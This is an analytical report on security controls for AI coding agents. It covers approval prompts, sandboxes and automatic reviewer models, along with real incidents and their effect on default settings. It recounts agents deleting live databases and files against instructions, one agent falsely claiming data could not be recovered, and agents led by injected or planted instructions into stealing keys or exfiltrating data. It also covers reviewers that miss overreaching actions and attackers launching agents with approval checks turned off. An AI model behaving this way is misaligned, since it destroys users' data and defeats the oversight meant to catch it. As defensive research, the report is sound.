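Most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A user can read the whole command and still not know what it will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs the code in setup.py, but the prompt does not show that code.

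That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). These figures illustrate ways that prompts fail, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out cases where a prompt prevented damage.

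Some users cannot judge the commands they are asked to approve. Anthropic originally relied on approval prompts in Claude Code because its typical user is a developer who can read shell commands. Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, has less technical users, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says they should not be expected to evaluate such commands. Cowork instead runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has chosen.

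Experts may also lack the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may be harmful because of something outside the action itself. Suppose an agent saves a customer list in a project folder on Monday and publishes the folder on Thursday. Publishing a folder is routine, and Thursday's approval prompt would not mention the list.

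### Willingness to refuse

Users can get on with their work at once if they approve a prompt, but have to deal with the consequences if they refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another way to do a task after a refusal, so refusing once may not stop them.

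Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. In August it reported 97%, higher than the 89% and 91% that Microsoft recorded for Windows prompts. Anthropic did not say in the August announcement how many users or prompts the 97% figure covers.

Users were much less compliant when Claude Code asked them to approve a plan for the work, rejecting 39% of plans. A programmer may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so this doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. But it suggests that people read plans, which are written in ordinary language and appear much less often than command prompts.

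### What the approval rate leaves open

As with the Windows prompts, a high approval rate does not by itself show that prompts fail to protect users. Suppose a programmer sees 100 prompts a day and approves 97% of them, and that one prompt in 1,000 (an invented figure) is harmful, or one every ten days. If the three daily refusals are random, the programmer has a 3% chance of refusing each harmful request. If the programmer instead recognizes and refuses every harmful request, and the other refusals are just changes of mind, the approval rate is still about 97%.

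The only way to tell these cases apart is to see what people do when a request is harmful. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. During each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

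The next table applies these rates to 100 working days, in which the imaginary programmer would see ten harmful requests.

| How the programmer refuses | Chance of refusing each harmful request | Harmful requests approved, on average | Chance of approving at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3% | 9.7 of 10 | Over 99.9% |
| As well as the testers | 13.6% | 8.6 of 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Perfectly | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

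The testers did better than chance, but not nearly well enough to rely on. Programmers would probably do better on their own projects, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a poor result for human review, since it was about to replace approval prompts as its default. Even so, the true detection rate would have to be several times higher than the testers' for prompts to stop most dangerous commands.

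### How users and organizations drop the prompts

Many people eventually stop answering prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced users let Claude Code run with automatic approval about twice as often as new users. The study traced this shift among people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, when the default still required manual approval. Anthropic interpreted the shift as users gradually building trust, but added that some may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

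Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which supports the idea that some had moved from checking each step to watching the whole job. But watching works only if the user is present and notices when something goes wrong. The people who became experienced users may have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

Others keep the prompts but write exceptions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python that can run any code, so in practice they allowed almost anything.

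Organizations are moving the same way. An October survey asked 1,100 people responsible for IT or security about their use of AI, and 70% said it could now decide and do things on its own that a person would have had to approve the year before (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Illumio, a security company that sells products that limit what systems can reach, published the survey, which covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

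Only 29% of organizations were comfortable with AI deploying code changes without supervision, and 26% with it granting or revoking access, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that most let AI do everything unsupervised. A company can drop approval for minor tasks and still want it for major ones, which may explain why 77% of companies in another survey hesitated to let AI act without human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*).

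Illumio's findings on what replaces the prompts are more worrying. In its survey, 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Illumio benefits from pointing out this gap, but the low figure fits what happens in Claude Code, where users who tire of prompts often write a broad exception.

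### Limits set by a sandbox

A sandbox makes most approval questions unnecessary. The operating system blocks access to anything outside the permitted folders and internet addresses, whether the cause is the agent's mistake, an attacker's hidden instructions or a script inside a package. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a program outside the sandbox handles connections, checking each address and asking the user about new ones.

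Anthropic reported that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. For the imaginary programmer, that would mean 16 prompts a day, down from 100.

Fewer prompts could also make people better at answering those that remain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who gets tired and found that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. The results for Anthropic's testers show how this could happen. Suppose a user catches 17% of harmful requests in the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% in the next 50, which averages 11%. With only 16 prompts a day, the user would still catch 17% of the harmful requests they saw. Asking less would be safer if at least 65% of all harmful requests still produced a prompt (0.65 × 17% = 11%). This ignores the harm that the sandbox would prevent on its own.

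A sandbox does not protect the project inside it or stop the agent from misusing a service it is allowed to contact. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file made Cowork send data to an attacker through an approved service. The sandbox had worked as designed, and Anthropic had to add a narrower check. The company now thinks of approving an address as allowing everything the agent can do there.

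### Review by a second model

An automatic reviewer handles approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. In some products it checks most commands. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and the sandbox's limits on files and the network stay the same.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review. A model first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it then reasons about the case before making a final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer interruptions.

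The first two rows of this table come from the same tests, and the last two from Anthropic's August announcement:

| What the reviewer had to catch | Number of cases | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
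| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | Not given | 7% |

The 17% is the most realistic of these figures but also the least precise. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an independent test, in which the reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

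Other companies have published less about what their reviewers miss. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the reviewer in Cursor, a coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They tested it on both routine and dangerous actions but give no miss rate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the reviewer in Codex, which approves around 99% of requests. An approval rate alone doesn't show how careful a person or a machine is, so this reviewer isn't necessarily more careless than a human who approves 97%.

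The reviewer blocked 89% of the commands that the human testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. At the reviewer's rate, about one of the imaginary programmer's ten harmful requests would get through, and the chance of at least one getting through would still be 69% (1 − 0.89¹⁰).

Adding human review would have helped very little in that study, because the testers caught only six commands that the reviewing model missed. Together, the testers and the model would have stopped 89.6% of the commands. The commands the model missed were also harder for people, who caught about 5% of them, compared with about 15% of those the model blocked.

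Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and another model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

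A reviewer that checks whether an action matches the user's wishes offers little protection when the user has been tricked. In a February 2026 security exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code instructions that secretly included stealing login keys. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. The employee had supplied the instructions, so a reviewer would have found no conflict with the user's request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network would reliably have stopped the theft.

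Users may also have little say in what the reviewer allows. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often a reviewer that users could barely control. Claude Code lets users add their own rules, but those who don't get Anthropic's defaults.

### Which controls are protective defaults

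A sandbox that starts with narrow file access and no network connection is a protective default, because the agent gets no further access until someone deliberately grants it. This protection doesn't weaken when the user gets tired, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a dangerous command.

Asking before every action meets the definition only formally. Nothing happens until the user clicks, but a person who has already answered 50 prompts and approves 95% of dangerous commands is hardly granting power deliberately. Users can still make a real decision if prompts are rare and easy to understand, so asking about a whole plan or an irreversible step makes more sense than asking about every command.

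An agent with all of the user's access has a permissive default, even if a good automatic reviewer filters its actions. The agent can do anything the reviewer fails to block, and no person has granted that power for the task. When the reviewer only considers exceptions to a sandbox, as in Codex, the default is still protective, but a model can loosen it.

By this definition, Anthropic's change in August 2026 replaced a default that was protective in form with a permissive one that probably prevents more harm. Turning on the sandbox for everyone would have been more protective, but Anthropic considers the sandbox high-maintenance because users must configure it for each new capability and some tasks do not work inside it.

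## Attacks and accidents that have already changed agent defaults

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, an online platform for making and running software, deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin had spent nine days using the agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a freeze, when the agent should have changed nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent had already been warned 11 times in capital letters. Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

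The warnings were only text in a conversation, so the agent could still write to the live database. Lemkin had not realized that each Replit app used a single database for both testing and real customers.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate the two. HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* reports that the change arrived the following Monday. It was a test version. New apps got it first, and Replit would move existing apps automatically, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of the company's announcement. The link between the accident and the new default is unusually clear, because the change took days and Masad gave the deletion as his reason.

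Replit's agent can no longer modify the live database, according to *Development and production*, and for most apps it can read only a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the test database, such as a deleted column, still carry over to the live database when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags those that could destroy data and waits for approval. The restriction covers databases that Replit manages, so it may not apply to an app connected to another company's database.

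Older apps took longer to fix. Some apps copied from other apps still shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on June 8, 2026. Replit published instructions for owners whose apps stopped working as a result.

Some users wanted the old default back. In a forum thread titled *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called the separation "honestly a little annoying" during active development. Another suggested connecting the live app to the test database, which would recreate the arrangement under which Lemkin lost his data.

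### Attacks through coding tools

Also in July 2025, a hacker planted a data-wiping instruction in the Amazon Q extension, which adds AWS's coding agent to the editor VS Code. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), someone claiming responsibility had submitted a change on July 13, and the instruction went out in the official July 17 release. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) adds that the planted code started the agent with an option that approves all its tools in advance.

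A syntax error kept the code from running. AWS (2025) replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. These steps made the extension harder to tamper with but did not change what the agent could do by default. In October, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that some commands could run without human confirmation, but AWS issued that bulletin in response to a security researcher's blog posts, not the July attack.

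The next attack succeeded. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool with about 6 million installations a week. These versions stayed available for four hours. Each contained a script that ran during installation, collected login keys and posted them publicly. If the script found Claude Code, Google's Gemini agent or Amazon Q on the computer, it also started that agent with its approval checks turned off and asked it to look for sensitive files.

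Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined how much the agents had helped the attackers. About half the victims had at least one of them installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of requests, and in some other cases Claude Code's bypass option did not work because the user had never accepted its warning. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini could only reach files in the project folder by default. The agents stole data in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files taken contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 leaked in the whole attack.

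The Gemini result is useful evidence about defaults because the folder limit still protected some users, though not all, after the attackers' script had turned off the approval prompts.

Nx's maker does not sell an agent, so it responded by tightening its own publishing process. A person must now approve each release, and the company no longer relies on a stored token. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* also describes an older default that helped the attackers. In February 2023 GitHub made automated jobs read-only by default in new repositories, but did not update existing ones. Nx's repository still had the old setting two and a half years later, so the attackers' code could write to it.

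In a similar attack on February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line coding agent. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reports that the only change was an install script that put OpenClaw on the user's computer. OpenClaw is not malicious, but it is a second agent with broad access, and users had not asked for it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the altered version was available for about eight hours. Cline revoked the token, released a clean version and changed its publishing method. Like AWS, it fixed the way the bad code had got in but did not change the agent's permissions.

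Both the Nx and Cline attacks depended on a default in npm, the standard JavaScript package installer, run by GitHub. When someone installed a package, npm automatically ran any install scripts in the package or its dependencies. Version 12, released in July 2026, blocks those scripts in dependencies unless the developer allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. It also no longer fetches dependencies from arbitrary web addresses. These changes protect agents as well as people, since coding agents often install packages.

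The change came more than ten months after the Nx attack, and it is hard to say which incident caused it. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) named none. GitHub later presented the new defaults as part of its response to software supply-chain attacks, and Durnas, in *npm v12 delivers one of the biggest security improvements in years*, listed Nx among the attacks that had exploited install scripts. But Robert, who checked the release dates in npm's registry, found that a rival installer, pnpm, had started blocking the scripts on January 7, 2025, before the Nx attack. The danger was already known, so npm's developers more likely responded to a long series of attacks than to any single one.

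In July 2026 GitHub also set Dependabot, which proposes package updates, to wait until a new version is at least three days old. Security updates are exempt. Attackers' versions of Nx and Cline were available for four and eight hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided both.

### How many OpenClaw servers were exposed

OpenClaw had several problems at once in early 2026. The most visible was the number of copies that anyone on the internet could reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) gave an early count, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported another by SecurityScorecard, a security rating firm. Penligent, a security company, collected others on its blog. The largest count comes from a public list described in AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, which is a weaker source than the rest.

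| Date | Who counted | Exposed instances | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2026 | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages with either of two earlier product names in the title |
| January 27 to February 8, 2026 | Bitsight | More than 30,000 | Everything seen during the period |
| Early February 2026 | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses | Its own continuous scans |
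| Shortly afterwards | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000, later more than 220,000 | A live total, refreshed every 15 minutes |
| Date not given | OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard | 250,586 | Entries on a public list |

The firms did not all count the same thing. SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 instances per address (40,214 / 28,663), so a firm that counts addresses gets a lower figure from the same data. A two-week count includes servers that were online only briefly, most of which a one-day count misses. A running total can also include servers that have since gone offline.

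Firms also identify the program in different ways. Censys searched for Clawdbot and Moltbot, the project's names before it became OpenClaw, so its search could miss copies with the new name. According to a post on longform.social, Censys can identify a program from several features of its response, while a simple Shodan search for the text a server sends finds only a fraction as many copies.

The totals don't measure how many agents a stranger could control, because scanners can find a control page even when it requires a login. Zheng and colleagues cite a KrebsOnSecurity investigation that found hundreds of control pages leaking complete configuration files, including keys to other services. That is far fewer than the headline counts. Similarly, most of the MongoDB servers visible online were not open. SecurityScorecard rated 63% of the copies it found as vulnerable, but a vulnerable copy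 may still require a login.

The exposure is also weak evidence that OpenClaw's default was permissive. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same computer, and its documentation recommends an encrypted connection for remote use. Owners, or hosts who set up copies for them, must have opened most of these servers to outside connections. The makers of Redis had also found that people override a local-only setting.

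### What OpenClaw changed

An OpenClaw flaw that became public around the start of February involved a default setting. If a user clicked a malicious link, the user's own browser could send OpenClaw's access token to an attacker, who could then control the agent and run commands on the computer. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, blame OpenClaw's default of exempting local connections from strict authentication. In response to the flaw, the security firm Hunt.io scanned for affected servers and published *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) on February 3.

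Malicious extensions were a separate problem. In early February, a reading list from the SANS Internet Storm Center cited the discovery of 341 malicious skills for OpenClaw.

The developers then tightened several settings. Steinberger (2026) announced the first changes on February 14 in *Security Hardening in v2026.2.13*, and OSV (2026) documents another fix in March. The notes for two test versions, *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1* and *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.5*, list more changes.

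| Date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2026 | Other programs could use high-risk tools through OpenClaw's web interface | OpenClaw blocks those tools there unless the operator allows them |
| March 2026 | Requests from the same computer could open the agent's display page without credentials | OpenClaw refuses them |
| March 31 test version | An extension could install despite a warning of dangerous code or a failed scan | OpenClaw stops the installation unless the user overrides it |
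| March 31 test version | Some local connections counted as logged in automatically | They need the access token |
| May test version | A setup code was enough to pair a new device | Someone must also approve the device |

The first changes came within about two weeks of the reports on the flaw and the malicious skills, and the most relevant ones came within two months. Their timing and content suggest that the incidents were the reason, though the developers did not say so as plainly as Masad had. Steinberger wrote about types of weakness, such as exposed credentials, and the notes on extensions and local connections include no reason for the changes.

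These releases closed particular ways of reaching the agent but barely reduced what it could do. In March, Ying and colleagues described an agent that ran directly on the owner's computer, without a sandbox and with the owner's access to the disk. They recounted a case in which OpenClaw deleted a user's entire inbox with no attacker involved, so a login requirement would not have helped. The user had told it not to delete any emails, but the program dropped that instruction when it shortened its record of a long conversation.

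### Whether damage makes protective defaults inevitable

Some developers think such incidents will keep accumulating until makers have to change their defaults. Torren, in *Opt-In Safety Is Just Liability Transfer*, gives the example of Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's library for building agents. Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the library and added a setting that requires confirmation before code runs, but left it off by default. Torren argues that making the safeguard optional mainly lets a maker blame the customer for the next breach.

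Torren compares agents to websites before Chrome changed its cookie default in 2020, and expects the damage to grow, as it did then, until a company with enough market power changes the default.

Replit took days to restrict its default and OpenClaw took weeks, while MongoDB had taken years to restrict its default everywhere. Many agents also update themselves, so a safer setting can reach people who never look for it. The example of npm shows that a series of attacks can eventually change a default that other programs have relied on for years.

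But Torren also mentions Content Security Policy, which lets a website restrict the code that browsers run on its pages. It has existed since 2012 and works well, but it is still optional. Few sites use it, even though websites have suffered plenty of damage in that time too. One likely reason for the difference is that Google could choose a single cookie rule that suited most sites, whereas each site needs its own list of permitted code. Separating test data from live data is like the cookie rule, because nearly every app benefits from it. Deciding which files and accounts a personal assistant needs is more like writing a content policy, because the answer varies by user.

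Someone must also be able to make the change. Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it could separate them without anyone else's permission. When several companies each supply a part, each can reasonably expect another to act. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running a Claude model, deleted the database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, lost three months of customer data and held both Cursor and the model responsible, while many people online blamed Crane.

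The accidents have continued. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, a year after Replit had dealt with the same confusion on its own platform. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent had mishandled Windows junctions, which make one folder appear inside another. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and erased a finished season.

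Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, and a list of accidents cannot show how often they happen. None of the later cases is as clearly linked to a new default as Lemkin's, which suggests that damage alone is not enough to change defaults.

Meanwhile, some defaults have moved towards fewer prompts. Claude Code began switching to auto mode on August 14, 2026, almost exactly a year after the Nx attack. Later that month, Digital Applied reported that AWS's coding agent Kiro also worked without step-by-step approval by default. AWS's documentation says that Kiro's alternative mode, in which the user reviews changes, "is a code review workflow, not a security control". The agent has the same abilities in both modes and writes its changes to disk before the user sees them.

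People review permission prompts poorly, so showing fewer of them does not necessarily reduce protection. Replit, OpenClaw and npm restricted what a program could reach or run, while Anthropic reduced the number of prompts. A maker could do both, and the restrictions would help, as a folder limit did when it stopped some of the Nx attackers' Gemini runs. However, Anthropic kept Claude Code's sandbox optional.

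Most of the new protections are also easy to remove. The `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` option overrides OpenClaw's block on suspicious extensions. Developers can approve install scripts in npm with a single command, and an agent trying to finish a failed installation could run that command itself unless its framework stops it. Claude Code kept the bypass option that the Nx attackers used, and many people still start sessions with it. Replit's restriction is harder to remove because no setting lets the agent write to the live database, so users have to rearrange their app to get around it.

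The incidents so far therefore support a weaker claim than Torren's. Damage has changed defaults quickly when the fault was specific, the fix caused most users little inconvenience, and one company controlled the setting. Damage has done much less to reduce the broad access that made the accidents so destructive.

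## Who could refuse to deal with a permissively configured agent

Mail operators could refuse an open relay because anyone could test for one. An agent's settings are much harder to see. If two people each ask an agent to order printer paper, one agent might run in a sandbox with a single shop login while the other can read every file on its owner's computer. The shop receives the same requests from both, so it cannot tell whether a person approved the purchase or what else the agent can reach.

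Outsiders can detect one permissive setting, a control page that lets anyone in without a login. A blocklist of such pages would be easy to compile, but it would miss every agent that has broad access and accepts no outside connections, which is how OpenClaw is set up by default. A website could also test the agents that visit it, much as ORBS tested mail servers, by hiding a harmless instruction in a page and seeing which agents follow it. The test would show which agents strangers can steer, but not how much damage a stranger could do with one.

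### Model providers

An agent needs a language model, and most people get theirs from a company that could refuse to supply it. The agent's framework sends that company the conversation, the list of available tools and the results of earlier actions, so the company can often work out which framework is in use and whether the agent can run commands. It can't reliably tell whether a sandbox would stop those commands or whether the user has to approve them.

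Anthropic restricted the use of its Claude models through OpenClaw in 2026, and changed the terms several times:

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Blocked outside tools that passed themselves off as Claude Code |
| April 4 | Stopped letting subscribers use their plans through OpenClaw and similar tools, which now required separate payment |
| May | Announced a separate monthly credit for such tools, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan |
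| June 15 | Paused the credit plan and said that outside apps still drew on subscription limits |

In April, Anthropic gave capacity as its reason for the cutoff. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that some people on plans costing $20 to $200 a month were using hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of computing beyond what they paid. Anthropic's own tools save money by reusing text that the model has already processed, which OpenClaw often failed to do. Cherny contributed code to OpenClaw to fix this, which suggests that Anthropic didn't consider the program too dangerous to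 serve.

The terms also had nothing to do with safety. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that people could still use Claude through outside frameworks if they paid for what they used, and their agents could keep the same permissions. The Next Web (2026) reported cost increases of up to 50 times, which would turn a $20 monthly bill into $1,000. An increase that large gives people a strong reason to use an agent less, but it doesn't encourage them to sandbox it.

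Anthropic's current rules have the same gap. *Legal and compliance* prohibits outside developers from offering Claude logins in their own apps or sending requests through their users' subscriptions. It governs whose login an agent uses and who pays, but sets no conditions on which files the agent can reach or what it can do without asking. According to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, the program can connect through a paid key or the owner's existing Claude Code login. Anthropic's latest notice on subscriptions, added in October to *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), is entirely about billing.

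A provider could make a sandbox a condition of service, but owners who disliked it could switch providers. A company blocked by AOL had no other way to reach AOL's customers, whereas one language model can often replace another. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, pointed out that OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported it. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced its credit plan in May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* gives instructions for switching to open models, including ones that run on the owner's computer, where no provider can refuse service.

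Suppose an owner would pay $30 a month more for Claude than for the next best model. Anthropic's refusal costs that owner at most $30 a month. If a sandbox would cause more than $30 worth of inconvenience a month, the owner will switch models and keep the permissive settings.

### Websites

Amazon has gone furthest in refusing other companies' agents. Its main dispute is with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. In October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and stop disguising Comet as Chrome, according to Search Engine Journal. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognize the assistant and block it. Amazon sued in November.

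The assistant is hard to recognize because it works through the user's own browser. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the browser loads an Amazon page as usual and the assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions on where to go next, which the browser carries out. Amazon therefore receives requests from its customer's computer, not directly from Perplexity.

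This arrangement also decided the first stage of the case. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws it had relied on. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit the first federal appeals court to rule on how those laws apply to agents.

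The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, and that Amazon can still sue over its terms of use. On September 10 the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

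Amazon can block an agent itself, without a court order. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, so it must have recognized Muse some other way in order to block it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

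One of Amazon's complaints about Muse concerns a relevant setting, how the agent handles logins. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps them in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. If Amazon had published a rule for handling logins and admitted every agent that followed it, agent makers would have had a good reason to comply.

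Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether. This excludes carefully restricted agents along with permissive ones, so neither the maker nor the owner gains anything by tightening the settings. Amazon's refusal also barely inconveniences the owner, who can still shop there by hand.

### What a signature proves

Websites could identify agents more reliably if the agents signed their requests. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, has promoted a scheme for this called Web Bot Auth since 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests in this way. It works roughly as follows:

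1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one on its website.
2. For each request, the company's software uses the private key to sign details such as the name of the site and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The agent sends the signature along with the request and says where to find the public key.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature. An impostor without the private key cannot produce a valid one.

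The scheme does for agents what the connecting address did for mail servers. A site can block one company's agent without blocking another's. Nobody can forge a company's name to get past a block or to damage that company's reputation.

A valid signature shows who sent a request, but not how the agent is configured. If a company signs requests for a million users, the site gets equally valid signatures from an agent that asks the user before every purchase and one that never asks.

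The company could add a signed statement about the settings, such as "this agent runs in a sandbox". That would be fairly credible if the company ran the agent on its own machines and had a reputation to protect. OpenClaw users run it on their own computers, so they could sign any statement they liked. Some processors can produce a signed record of the software a computer has loaded, which would make lying harder. Each site's operator would then have to decide which of many versions and combinations of settings to accept, and would learn a lot about visitors' computers.

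Companies also have little reason to make their agents sign if sites mainly use signatures to block agents. Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant made commercial sense for this reason. A site that wants agents to identify themselves has to treat signed agents better than unsigned ones, for instance by letting signed agents make purchases and limiting the others to browsing.

### Operating systems and extension registries

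An operating system controls the files and devices that an agent is trying to reach, so it can block the agent without checking the framework's settings. If Windows denies access to a folder, the agent can't open it, even if the framework would have allowed it.

Microsoft began testing such limits in November 2025. A preview version of Windows 11 included a setting for "experimental agentic features" that was off by default and could be turned on only by an administrator. Agents that use these features run under their own accounts and in their own desktop session, separate from the user's. Microsoft initially let them read and change files in common folders such as Documents and Downloads, but later said that they would have to ask for permission.

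These limits apply only to agents built to use Microsoft's features, so developers of permissive agents can avoid them by not using those features. When someone installs OpenClaw as an ordinary program, Windows gives it the same access to that person's files as any other ordinary program. Microsoft could restrict ordinary programs too, but backup software, photo editors and programming tools need that access, so the change would cause more compatibility problems than User Account Control did.

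Extension registries control much less. In February 2026, after researchers found hundreds of malicious skills, OpenClaw began using the scanning service VirusTotal to check skills on the ClawHub registry. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills judged malicious and shows a warning on suspicious ones. Scanners often disagree about whether a skill is malicious, and a harmful instruction written in plain English may look like a harmless one.

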